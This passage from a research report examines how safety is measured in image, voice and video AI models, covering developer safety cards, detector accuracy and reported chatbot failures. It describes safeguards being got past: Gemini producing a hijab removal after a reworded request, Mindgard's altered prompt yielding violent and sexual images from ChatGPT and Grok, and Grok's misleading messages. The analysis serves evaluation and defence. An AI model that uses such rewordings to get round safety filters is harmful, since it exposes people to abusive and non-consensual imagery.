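| Hate | not given | not given | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | not given | not given | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The comparison favours the new model, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that Advanced Voice Mode handled badly. In an extreme case, if two systems each failed on 10% of requests but never on the same ones, a test made up only of the old system's failures would give the old system a score of 0 and the new one a score of 1, although they are equally safe overall. OpenAI's selection was clearly less extreme, and some of the gains are large enough to probably reflect real progress. But the size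 of the gains is weak evidence of how much safer ordinary conversations became.

On real recordings, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 for emotional reliance, down from its predecessor's 0.88. The selection favoured GPT-Live-1, so the drop is more worrying than it first looks. It is not statistically significant, which suggests that OpenAI had at most a few hundred recordings on the subject. On synthetic prompts, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI notes that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that some users keep pushing the model towards unsafe answers. Prompts written from a policy may be too clear-cut to show how a model fosters reliance over a long conversation.

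Most of the subjects in both sets are ones a text test would cover. None covers mocking or threatening delivery, and OpenAI does not say whether its grader heard the replies or read transcripts. GPT-Live's tests ran with delegation on, so a good score may partly reflect the safety training of the text model that did the harder work.

Red teamers examined some risks specific to voice, including impersonation and childlike voices. They worked with the system-level safeguards switched off, so they were testing the models' own training. OpenAI says the models' behavior on voice cloning and impersonation already complied with its policies by default, which is reassuring after the GPT-4o incident, but it gives no failure rates. It also doesn't report how quickly the live checks interrupt an unsafe answer, so readers can't tell how much of the answer a listener would hear. OpenAI has since published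 a card for a newer version, GPT-Live-1.1.

Video combines the problems of images and speech. OpenAI's checks on Sora 2's frames and audio transcripts could miss harm that comes from pairing a harmless sentence with a harmless picture. The system can detect such a combination only if at least one of its safety models analyzes the words and frames together.

### What outsiders cannot check

Figures from different companies are hard to compare because their tests differ. For example, *A Safety Report*, an outside evaluation, found that Google's Nano Banana Pro gave safe results on 52% of a benchmark called T2ISafety, and that ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 did so on 40%. These results do not show that OpenAI's generator is safer, even though its figure of 1.09% looks much better, because the tests used different prompts and different rules for what counts as unsafe.

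In the evaluation, Nano Banana Pro tended to alter prompts to make the pictures safer, while Seedream relied on blocking requests. When a request got past Seedream's filters, the picture was often highly toxic or disturbing. Altering prompts gives some protection even when a filter fails, but users may not know that the system changed their request.

OpenAI chooses its own test prompts and keeps them private. The secrecy is reasonable, since published prompts could end up in training data and make later scores meaningless. But nobody outside the company can check how hard the prompts are, which harms they leave out, or whether OpenAI adjusted its safeguards using similar ones, so outsiders cannot tell whether a low unsafe output rate comes from good safeguards or easy prompts. OpenAI says the Images 2.5 results apply only to a fixed set of adversarial prompts and the configurations it tested.

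The company also decides what counts as unsafe, and its rules change. OpenAI tried to stop its earlier DALL·E generators from producing any picture of a public figure. In 2025, it began to allow pictures of adult public figures, subject to its other rules and a right to opt out, so a picture that counted as a failure under the old policy could count as a success under the new one. By the time of Images 2.5, OpenAI had also moved from matching images against a list of forbidden content towards judging how much harm they could really do. The fall from 2.9% in the 2025 card to 1.09% in the 2026 card is therefore not a reliable measure of progress. The comparison between Images 2.5 and Images 2.0 is sounder, because OpenAI ran both generators on the same prompts.

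None of these figures measures how often the output is harmful when the text refuses. The 2025 tests treat a refusal as a decision not to start the image generator. The Images 2.5 tests classify each result by what happened to the image and don't record what the chat model wrote with it. A reply that contained both a refusal and an unsafe image would count only as an unsafe image.

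## Reported cases from public chatbots and generators

Journalists and security researchers test the same chatbots that the public uses, and unlike OpenAI's figures, their reports sometimes cover both the text and the picture. They show that these chatbots do produce forbidden or disturbing pictures. In one test, Gemini refused in writing to edit a picture, then made the same edit when the request was reworded. None of these reports describes a chatbot refusing in text and producing the refused picture in the same reply.

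### A refusal that did not survive a new wording

The Guardian gave four chatbots an AI-generated picture of a woman wearing a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. Young (2026) summarised the results on 1 October in *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*. Gemini refused, writing that it could not alter someone's appearance without consent. But when the Guardian asked Gemini to make the woman look more "western", it produced a picture of her without the hijab.

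The newspaper also tested other clothing. The table combines Young's summary with the fuller summary in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini Removed a Hijab From an AI-Generated Image* (2026).

| Requested edit | ChatGPT | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a woman's hijab | Made the edit | Made the edit | Refused, then made it after a rewording |
| Remove a Sikh man's turban | Made the edit | Not given | Refused, then made it after a rewording |
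| Remove a nun's habit | Made the edit | Not given | Made the edit |
| Remove a woman's dress | Refused | Refused | Not given |

The fourth chatbot, Claude, can't edit or produce images. It wrote that it would not remove someone's hijab even if it could, but there is no image output to compare with that statement. All four companies declined to comment.

Gemini refused one of the Guardian's requests and produced the picture in reply to a later one. Both requests asked for an edited picture and only the wording changed, as in the experiment where Janus-Pro refused most requests for feet but few requests for "secondary balance units". The case is therefore not a cross-request mismatch, which is a difference between output channels. The later reply could still be a harmless-text mismatch on its own, depending on what Gemini wrote beside the picture, but neither Young nor Bot Mutiny quotes that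 text.

The reworded request was also broader. It reportedly asked for a "western" look and left the details to Gemini, so a filter for requests to remove a hijab might have missed it.

Gemini's stated reasons don't explain its behaviour well. It wrote that it could not remove head coverings from photos of real people, but the woman in the picture did not exist. It also wrote that the edit would require guessing what was under the hijab, yet it removed the nun's habit, which requires the same guess.

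Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a US think tank, told the Guardian that edits like ChatGPT's and Grok's removal of the hijab are harmful but may not clearly violate platform rules. If they don't, the rules are at fault, and better enforcement would not help. The Guardian ran its test after a French politician posted a picture of a real Muslim woman altered to remove her hijab, though it could not establish what software he had used. Estadão's *Muçulmana processa X por montagens do Grok que removem hijab* reports that a Muslim writer is suing the social network X over Grok edits that removed her hijab.

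ChatGPT and Grok both refused to remove the dress. But when the Guardian asked Grok a follow-up question, it offered a "less explicit version" of the edit, such as changing the dress to underwear. A text-only test would count Grok's first answer as a successful refusal and miss the later offer. It is unclear from either summary whether the Guardian accepted the offer.

### Disturbing pictures from a request to restore a photo

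In 2026, Kris Kashtanova posted on X that ChatGPT produced strange pictures when someone asked it to restore a photo without attaching one. Other users replied with unsettling examples. In *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, Gangwar (2026) described trying this on both chatbots in June.

ChatGPT kept replying, correctly, that there was no attachment. It generated new pictures only after Gangwar uploaded a blank white image, and some of them were disgusting. Gemini returned the blank image unchanged but generated new pictures when there was no attachment. Most of Gemini's pictures were fairly harmless, but Gangwar thought one bordered on illegal and did not publish it.

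ChatGPT's answer that there was no photo was not a safety refusal, and it included no picture. The disturbing pictures may have come with harmless text, but Gangwar quotes only what ChatGPT wrote later, when questioned about them. Google and OpenAI had not replied to a request for comment when the article was published.

On 18 June, the BBC reported a more serious version in *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, slightly altered a widely shared prompt and used it to get ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, to produce pictures of nudity, graphic violence and what Mindgard took to be signs of sexual violence. The BBC saw some of the pictures and withheld the prompt.

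ChatGPT also gave the pictures titles, such as "Grim crime scene aftermath" for one of a dead young woman covered in blood. That title could head an ordinary news story, and the BBC mentions no written refusal, so this is best classed as a harmless-text mismatch. It differs from modal aphasia, in which a model can draw something it can't describe, because some part of ChatGPT had an accurate description of this picture. If the title came before the picture, a text filter could have used it to stop the request. If it came afterwards, it could still have triggered a closer check before the user saw anything.

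Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told the BBC that the prompt looked innocent and that ChatGPT had produced gory and sexualised pictures of "its own volition". Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) describes a less innocent-sounding prompt, so the pictures are weak evidence that ChatGPT turns to violence unprompted. They are better evidence of a gap in OpenAI's check of finished pictures, because a gory picture is no harder to recognise when the request looked harmless.

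Mindgard says it alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated response. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Mindgard found that further small changes to the prompt still produced concerning pictures. This may be because the new safeguards mainly recognise the prompt rather than the picture, but OpenAI's statement is too general to confirm it.

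In July, Mindgard said the technique also worked on Grok. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt. Mindgard said repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

Both accounts can be true. If the prompt produced a forbidden picture on one attempt in 20, and each attempt was independent, someone who tried it five times would have a 77% chance of seeing only refusals, while someone who tried it 60 times would have a 95% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture. Grok's developer did not respond to Axios.

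### Grok's written messages in early 2026

Grok had already caused a much larger scandal in late December 2025, when it began granting many requests from X users to alter photos that other people had posted, often to put women in revealing clothing. Its account on X posted the results publicly. xAI did not comment for days, and some journalists relied on what Grok had written, which was unreliable evidence of what the company or the image generator was doing.

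On 28 December, Grok made a sexualised image of two young girls. It later wrote an apology expressing deep regret and saying that xAI was reviewing the matter. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) explains that a user had asked Grok to write the apology and that xAI had not posted it. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* criticises newsrooms for treating it as a corporate admission when the user had requested "a heartfelt apology note". Because Grok wrote the apology in a later reply, it doesn't show what text accompanied the original image or whether anyone at xAI was reviewing the matter.

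On 9 January, Grok's account began sending another misleading message, telling non-subscribers who requested pictures that "image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers". Gold found in the CNN story *After ‘Digital Undressing’ Criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok Limits Some Image Generation* that the limit covered only one way of using Grok on X. Anyone could still edit a picture with a button on X, and Grok's own website and app still made images and video for free. Fortune (2026) took the message to mean that the vast majority of users had lost access.

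This is the closest of the reported cases to a text refusal for something the product would still do. The message's fixed wording suggests that software around the model supplied it, which would make it a system-level block with a written notice. The message was not a judgement about safety, since a paying user could make the same request. The case is not a same-reply mismatch, because no picture came with the message, or a cross-request mismatch, because the user asked for a picture each time. A safety test of Grok that used only replies on X would have recorded a block and missed the other routes to the same kind of picture.

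X announced further limits on 14 January. The company said it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing, according to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026). The announcement did not mention religious clothing, and Grok would still remove a hijab in October.

For Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters then checked whether Grok still produced sexualised pictures by giving it requests framed as real abuse. Malwarebytes reports that Grok did so for 45 of 55 prompts, and that in 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had told it that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, Grok edited some photos after being told that they showed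 abuse victims.

Five days later, Grok produced sexualised pictures for 29 of 43 prompts (67%), down from 82%. The drop is not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that Grok had improved. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts in text, did not produce the pictures, and warned the reporters against making non-consensual content. Developers can evidently offer image editing and still block requests this blatant.

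### What the cases leave unknown

Reuters' counts are the closest these reports come to a failure rate, but they cover only requests that the reporters designed to be abusive. They also count only pictures and not the accompanying text responses, so they can't be used to calculate a conditional mismatch rate.

Fortune (2026) reported that AI Forensics, a nonprofit group, analysed 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. In 2% of them, or about 400, someone appeared to be 18 or younger. SmarterArticles describes a WIRED review of 500 Grok images from 6 to 9 January. About 5% showed a woman whose religious or cultural clothing Grok had either removed or added. If WIRED's sample was random, the true share was probably between 3% and 7%.

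The percentages in these samples are shares of the pictures Grok made. Requests that Grok refused without making a picture are missing, so the samples can't show how often it refused harmful requests. But Grok's replies on X were public, so researchers could have saved the text along with each picture and looked for replies in which the text refused but the picture was harmful. That would have been an unusually large test of a product in ordinary use.

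Single cases are even less useful for estimating a rate, because people mostly publish the chatbot's failures. Suppose a chatbot produces a forbidden picture on 1% of attempts and 20 newsrooms each try it five times. The chance that at least one newsroom gets a forbidden picture is 63%. Readers would probably hear about that picture and not about the 99 or so attempts the chatbot handled correctly. Axios is a useful exception because it reported its own unsuccessful attempts alongside Mindgard's successful ones.

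Mindgard's business is finding such weaknesses, so it benefits from publicity about them. That is no reason to doubt the pictures, some of which the BBC saw. But Mindgard's researchers were looking for failures, so their results do not show how often an ordinary user would meet one. Reports may also favour pictures over speech, since a picture is easy to save and publish. The public learned from OpenAI's own testing that GPT-4o had imitated users' voices.

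Counting news stories can also overstate the number of separate failures. Malwarebytes links Mindgard's prompt to the same viral request that Gangwar tried, and Mindgard later used the technique on Grok. The ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok reports from June and July therefore describe variations on one weakness. Young, Bot Mutiny and SmarterArticles all describe the same Guardian test. Retelling can also introduce mistakes. Bot Mutiny dates xAI's limits on edits of people in revealing clothing to May, although Reuters had already published a test of Grok under those limits on 3 February.

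The cause of a failure is even harder to learn from these cases. Reporters often ask the chatbot to explain, but its answer is generated text rather than a record of what the system did. ChatGPT's first answer to the Guardian was that removing a hijab only changes a head covering, but after further questions it answered that this could seriously violate someone's privacy. Its replies to Gangwar described its picture as a "hallucinated scene" and agreed that it should have said there was nothing to restore. SmarterArticles treats the chatbots' answers about the hijab as evidence that their rules guard only against exposing skin. The pattern of edits fits that interpretation, but the explanations add little evidence, because ChatGPT could have generated them from the same pattern in the conversation.

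Even a complete record of a conversation would be consistent with several causes. Gemini might not have connected "western" with the hijab until the picture was finished, or a filter might have recognised the explicit request but missed the vague one. Only Google could tell these apart, by checking its internal logs.

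## How harm in images and speech is detected

People can check a small set of outputs themselves, but a test with thousands of outputs needs a detector, a program that decides which of them are harmful. A detector's recall is the share of harmful items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags by mistake. A low rate of unsafe outputs can mean that the model is safe or that the detector has poor recall, and only testing the detector can distinguish the two. Filters such as OpenAI's output monitor are also detectors, so they can let harmful outputs reach users or block harmless ones.

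### Judging the picture

A conventional image classifier scores a picture on a few fixed categories, such as nudity or gore, and misses any harm outside them. A vision-language judge model also takes in a written rule or question, so a developer can change what it detects without retraining it.

Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes an image classifier built on a small vision-language model. The classifier takes one image and one policy, and returns the probability that the image breaks the policy. The developer sets the probability at which the system blocks the image. Google trained it to detect sexually explicit material, violence and gore, and dangerous content such as bomb-making.

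Google tested the classifier on about 500 generated pictures for each of the three policies. Recall was about 90% for each policy, and precision, the share of flags that are correct, ranged from 80% for violence to 96% for dangerous content. These figures probably overstate the classifier's accuracy, because Google produced the test pictures in much the same way as some of the training pictures. Precision also depends on how common the harm is. In the violence test, 32% of the pictures broke the policy, and the published figures imply that the classifier flagged about 10% of the harmless ones. If only 1% of pictures were violent, about 8% of its flags would be correct.

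Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same detector. Google tested ShieldGemma 2 on sexual content from UnsafeBench, a public set of labelled images, and reports an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 64.2%. *KidsNanny* (2026) reports 76.7% for the same detector on the same category. Google relabelled the images under its own policies, which left fewer counted as harmful, and the two tests may also have used different thresholds.

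Zhu and colleagues independently tested detectors on the kinds of images their benchmark covers, such as forged records and diagrams of dangerous procedures. The test used 500 generated images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless images of the same types.

| Detector | Harmful images flagged | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
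| Llama Guard 4, image only | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, image and request | 43.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general safety policy | 62.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with separate checks for each type of harm | 90.8% | 0% |

ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless images equally often, so its flags were no use for detecting this kind of harm. Google did not train it to recognise forgeries, and lists harm that depends on text in an image among its limitations. The result therefore shows the risk of using a detector outside its intended range more than it shows poor performance within that range.

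Shieldstral is a newer classifier from the French company Mistral that answers a yes-or-no question about text, an image or both. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, report that it averaged an F1 of 83.8% on three image benchmarks, compared with 77.6% for the next-best detector. On Zhu and colleagues' images, its recall was 44%, equivalent to an F1 of about 61%. The drop is even larger for LlavaGuard, which scored 81.4% on its own developers' benchmark, the highest of any detector.

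Llama Guard 4's recall tripled when it was also given the user's request, though some of that gain may come from recognising harmful requests. When used to test outputs, such a detector might flag a harmless picture because the request was harmful.

GPT-5.4 did best when it checked separately for each of five types of harm. Zhu and colleagues based these checks on the five types in their benchmark, so GPT-5.4's recall would probably be lower on other images. It produced no false positives on 200 harmless images, but that result is consistent with a true rate as high as 1.8%, which would matter a lot in a test where harm is rare.

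### Reading the words in a picture

A detector can find harmful text in a picture by extracting the words with optical character recognition and passing them to a text classifier, which scores them. This method misses everything in the picture except the words, and it can misread them.

Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, tested detection on offensive words drawn by five image generators. Their text classifier flagged all of the words in the prompts. When it was run on words extracted from the pictures, it flagged 91% of those from FLUX, 76% from SD3 and 50% from SDXL. Two detectors designed for unsafe scenes did worse, flagging between 6% and 46%, depending on the detector and the generator.

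Many misses came from the generator's small spelling mistakes, which a person easily reads past. But SDXL draws text poorly, so its 50% may include some words that nobody could recognise, and missing those would not be an error.

Extracting the words from an image also removes their context. Kumar and colleagues give the example of "yellow fever", which means a disease on a hospital sign but can be an offensive sexual remark when it appears beside people of a particular ethnicity. A classifier trained on offensive language would also be poor at finding dangerous instructions, which can be politely worded.

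### Transcripts and judges that listen

The equivalent method for speech is to transcribe the recording and classify the transcript. This method misses tone, the speaker's identity and sounds other than words. A listening judge evaluates the audio itself, sometimes with a transcript, and returns a verdict or score.

Kang and colleagues' detector analyses the sound and classifies a transcript separately, then combines the results. They report about 15% better accuracy than Gemini 3, in roughly half the time. But they kept a harmful clip for their benchmark only if a transcript filter had failed to flag it. The benchmark is therefore a good test of what transcripts miss, but it can't show how often a transcript would have been enough.

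Ivry and Watanabe compared how judge models rated the safety of dialogues when given transcripts, audio or both. They took 100 harmless synthetic dialogues and had GPT-4o replace one turn at a time with an unsafe one, in eight categories and at five levels of severity. This produced 24,000 unsafe dialogues, and they used a speech synthesizer to voice the new turns. The judge models rated each dialogue's safety from 0 to 1.

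The sensitivity measure is the drop in a judge's average rating from the harmless dialogues to the unsafe ones, at the severity level where the drop is smallest. A score of zero means the judge gave that level the same average rating as harmless speech. Because the score is a difference in ratings, it can't be read as a recall rate.

Llama, a text model given only transcripts, had the highest sensitivity, 0.457, when the transcript was the exact script. Its sensitivity fell to 0.282 with transcripts from the larger version of Whisper, a speech recognition program, even though Whisper got only about 2% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that the harm often depends on very few words, so a small error can remove the evidence.

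Adding audio to an exact transcript barely changed the sensitivity of two audio models used as judges, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. However, it raised the share of pairs that Qwen2-Audio ordered correctly by severity from 67% to 80%.

The design favours transcripts because GPT-4o wrote the harm into the words, so the results provide little evidence about harmless words spoken in a menacing voice. The results are also unstable. Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity with both audio and transcript was 0.231 in the full evaluation but −0.114 in a separate comparison of six judges, meaning it rated some unsafe dialogues as safer than the harmless ones. Changing only the judge's instructions could move sensitivity by up to 0.4, so small differences between judges are weak evidence that one is better.

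### Whether listening judges use tone

A judge model can receive a recording and still base its verdict on the words alone. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) tested for this in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* by keeping the words fixed and changing the tone. They synthesized 189 sentences, each with two emotions, and wrote a suitable reply to each version. A judge heard one version and chose between the two replies, so guessing would be right half the time.

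Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the 11 judges, chose correctly 55.2% of the time, or 65.3% when instructed to focus on emotion and tone. It scored 91.0% when given both versions and asked to match them to the replies. It could evidently detect the difference in tone but often failed to use it when judging a single recording, as an automated test would normally require.

The human raters did no better on single recordings, with a median of 63%. Some of the sentences may have been ambiguous, so this part of the audit is weak evidence that the judges are worse than people.

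The second part is much stronger evidence. In its longer conversations, the user becomes frustrated at one of two points, and the right reply depends on which. The five human raters scored between 88% and 94%, but no judge scored above 55% when given one conversation at a time.

Both parts of the audit concern the user's tone, not the assistant's. A judge that ignores frustration in a user's voice might also ignore mockery in an assistant's, but the audit did not test this. *Beyond Content* provides more direct evidence. It found that general-purpose audio models rarely identified the voice as the source of harm. If a speech test uses such a model as its judge and finds no harmful delivery, that is weak evidence that the delivery was safe.

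### Judging text and image together

Some harm appears only when a detector considers text and image together. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photo taken from a rooftop with the words "I've always wondered what falling feels like". The Apple team built 8,187 pairs of real photos and written queries. Human annotators labelled the photo, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe.

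Models correctly classified about 90% of photo-text pairs when the photo, the text and the combination were all unsafe. When only the combination was unsafe, accuracy fell to 20–55%. In 34% of the errors on combinations, the model had judged both parts correctly on their own, so better recognition of each part would not have fixed them. The models also tended to flag harmless combinations that had one unsafe part, such as a disturbing historical photo paired with an educational question about it.

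In a simpler version with only safe and unsafe labels, the best of the 17 models had an F1 of 74.6%, compared with 91% for the annotators. The annotators' score is somewhat inflated because Palaskar and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own label. The pairs are also examples of what a user might send to a model, so the results may not apply exactly to a generated picture and its caption.

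The study found that models' verdicts on a photo-text pair agreed more closely with their verdicts on the text than with those on the photo. This could be a serious problem in a test for same-reply mismatches, because a polite refusal might lead a judge to label the whole reply safe despite a harmful picture. Nobody has published a test of this, but a tester can avoid the risk by having the judge grade the picture before it sees the text.

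Grading each part separately misses harm that exists only in the combination, so a third check has to consider the parts together. Shieldstral's training includes questions about the image, the text and the two together, but its developers label the combination unsafe if either part is unsafe. That rule correctly labels a harmful picture beside a refusal, but it does not teach the model to recognise two harmless parts that become harmful together.

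### Frames and soundtracks

The way to check a video with the least computation is to run an image detector on a sample of its frames. The detector classifies each frame separately and can miss anything that happens between the sampled frames. A video model takes in a sequence of frames, so it can also use their order.

In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on a video generator that shows each short chunk as soon as it is ready. Each clip had 81 frames and lasted about five seconds. For 374 unsafe requests, they measured the average number of harmful frames a viewer would see before the detector stopped the clip. They also ran 225 harmless requests.

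| Detector | Harmful frames shown per unsafe request | Harmless clips stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0% |
| Image detector, 2 frames a second | 12.10 | 0.9% |
| Image detector, 16 frames a second | 9.36 | 1.3% |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 1.8% |

The image detector examined every frame at 16 frames a second, so gaps in sampling did not cause the 9.36 harmful frames it let through. Some harm isn't visible in any single frame. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026), people who saw single frames from certain harmful clips blocked 5.4% of them, about the same as the 4.6% they blocked from control clips. The false alarm rates in the table differ by only one or two clips, so they do not show which detector is more prone to false alarms.

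The video model's result is inflated because the model was also used to help produce the labels it was tested against. Cao and colleagues counted a chunk as harmful if any of five automatic checks, including the video model, flagged it. To validate these labels, they had 50 people judge 790 chunks without seeing the automatic verdicts. The people agreed with 96.1% of the harmful labels, but the labels covered only 82.8% of the chunks that the people considered harmful. Every detector was therefore tested against labels that missed about one in six harmful chunks.

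A soundtrack needs the same checks as other speech, and at least one check has to consider it together with the frames.

### How detector errors distort a rare rate

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester collects 10,000 replies that each contain a text refusal and a picture, and 1% of the pictures are harmful. The detector catches 90% of the harmful pictures and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

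| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful picture | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless picture | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 flags (31%) are correct. Counting flags would give a conditional mismatch rate of 2.88%, almost three times the true rate. The same detector would give a rate of about 2% even if none of the pictures were harmful.

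The tester can correct for this with a standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to judge models:

true rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the example, this gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), which is 1%. But the estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate. If the tester assumed a rate of 2.5%, the estimate would fall to 0.43%, and at 3% it would be negative. Measuring a 2% false positive rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 harmless pictures with reliable human labels, far more than the 200 in Zhu and colleagues' test.

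*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the detector is weak. ShieldGemma 2's results on Zhu and colleagues' images are an extreme case. At those error rates, it would flag 5.5% of a set with no harmful images and 5.6% of a set with only harmful images, so no formula could recover the true rate of harmful images from its flags.

A detector with no false positives can be just as misleading if its recall is low. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which concerns text agents, points out that a flag rate near zero then gives almost no information about the true rate. With LlavaGuard's recall of 1.6%, a set of 100 harmful images would produce no flags about one time in five.

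Harm rates for text and images are also hard to compare because the two usually need different detectors. Suppose that 1% of a model's text and 1% of its images are harmful, and that both detectors have 90% recall. If the text detector wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless items and the image detector 2%, the tester will report harm rates of 1.4% for text and 2.9% for images. The model would appear about twice as unsafe in images, even though the true rates are equal. A single judge can cause the same error if it is more lenient on one channel, as *UniSAFE*'s judge models appear to have been on text.

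### When people need to check

When harm is rare, people need to check every flagged picture or recording. In the example, they would check 288 pictures instead of 10,000 and could remove the 198 false alarms, but they would not find the 10 harmful pictures that the detector missed. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged pictures would contain only about one of those 10, so it is more practical to measure recall separately, on a set with many harmful pictures of the same kind. If recall is 90%, dividing the 90 confirmed cases by 0.9 gives an estimated total of about 100.

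Human raters also make mistakes. Ivry and Watanabe's raters caught 97% of the unsafe dialogues but also flagged 15% of the harmless ones, perhaps because most of the dialogues were unsafe and they came to expect harm. At those rates, one person checking the 288 flagged pictures would correctly label about 87 as harmful and mislabel about 30 harmless ones. Having several people judge each picture helps if they don't all make the same mistakes.

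Checking only flagged items does not work for harms that detectors mostly miss, which may include a threatening tone and words that are harmful only beside a picture. People need to judge a random sample of whole replies instead, looking at the request, the text and the picture or recording together. If they found 10 harmful replies in a sample of 1,000, the true rate would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%, which is a wide range but doesn't depend on a detector.

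## What existing evaluations leave out

Most safety tests of multimodal models save only the text output, so even a perfect detector could not check the generated images, speech or video. Some models also do well on these tests partly because they misunderstand the request.

### What developers report about speech models

*Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published documents for 38 models that accept speech and follow open-ended instructions. Only 11 models had a documented safety evaluation that named the languages it covered, and eight of those evaluations were in English only. The other three covered Raon Speech (English and Korean), SeaLLMs-Audio (English and three Southeast Asian languages) and Phi-4-multimodal (eight languages). The documents for another three models, outside these 11, described safety tests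 without naming a language.

The survey also lists the channels that developers tested, and ten of the 11 evaluations judged only text. The exception, Raon Speech's, included speech output. Some of the models can't speak, so judging only their text isn't an omission, but Qwen3-Omni can. The tests listed for Gemini 3 and Gemma 4, two of the three models with no named language, used text and image inputs but no audio.

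These figures cover only what developers publish, and they may test more than they publish. The researchers searched the documents for terms such as "red teaming" and "toxicity", so they could have missed evaluations described in other words.

### Safe by accident

The same paper introduces RedVox, a benchmark of harmful and stereotyping requests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Fifty-two researchers volunteered to record the requests in their own voices. Half agreed to have their recordings released, and the published results use only those recordings. The spoken requests put the harmful part in the recording and a short follow-up question in text. GPT-5.5 graded the replies using a transcript of each recording.

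| Model | Unsafe | Controversial | Safe by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2 | 1.1% | 3.2% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 13.2% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3.4% | 7.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 5.4% | 12.4% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.9% | 13.6% | 3.5% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 16.1% | 16.8% | 4.8% |
| Voxtral | 21.9% | 18.4% | 0.8% |

Across the models, 5.1% of the English replies were unsafe, compared with 10.0% in the other languages. Savoldi and colleagues also controlled for the model and the type of request, and counted controversial replies as well as unsafe ones. In that analysis, the increase over English was clear for Spanish, Italian and French but not for German. English-only evaluations would therefore have made most of these models look safer than they are.

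A reply is "safe by accident" if it is harmless because the model misunderstood the request. Such a reply is no evidence that the model would refuse the request if it understood it. GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest unsafe rate but also by far the most accidentally safe replies. Its lead is probably real, because only 1.2% of its replies were unsafe when the accidentally safe ones are left out. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would overtake it only if both models would have answered more than about 17% of the misunderstood requests unsafely. GPT-realtime-2 also misunderstood non-native speakers of English more often than native speakers, so some of its apparent safety may disappear as it gets better at understanding accents.

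The 9.9% is uncertain. To validate the judge, GPT-5.5, people labelled 250 replies and found a misunderstanding in only nine. A judge that never reported a misunderstanding would have been right about the other 241, so the high agreement on this question is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 can detect one. The judge also gave the unsafe label to only 57% of the replies that people considered unsafe, though most of its errors involved the controversial category.

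Images and video have the same problem, because a poor image or video can be harmless simply by leaving out what the user asked for. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven video generators. The four open ones never refused, yet only 34% to 46% of openly harmful requests led to harmful videos. When the harmful intent was less explicit, the range fell to 14% to 26%. Potter and colleagues attribute this fall to the generators' limited ability, not to better safety.

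Amazon's Nova Reel was much safer on the openly harmful requests, mainly because it refused 81% of them. It produced harmful videos for 8%. If both figures are shares of all the requests, about 42% of the videos it made were harmful, compared with 34% for the open generator VideoCrafter2. VideoCrafter2 never refused, so its harmless videos need another explanation. It may be less able to produce what a request describes, since it had the lowest average score, by a small margin, on the benchmark's test of whether videos match their descriptions. But Vchitect-2.0 scored much higher on that test than OpenSora 1.2 and was no more harmful, so this ability can't explain all the differences between generators.

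One remedy is to grade output quality separately from harm. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) gave video generators a picture and a written request, had a judge model rate frames from each video for harm, and also scored how well the video matched the request. A video that matches the request poorly may be harmless only because the generator failed to produce what was requested.

### What the main benchmarks cover

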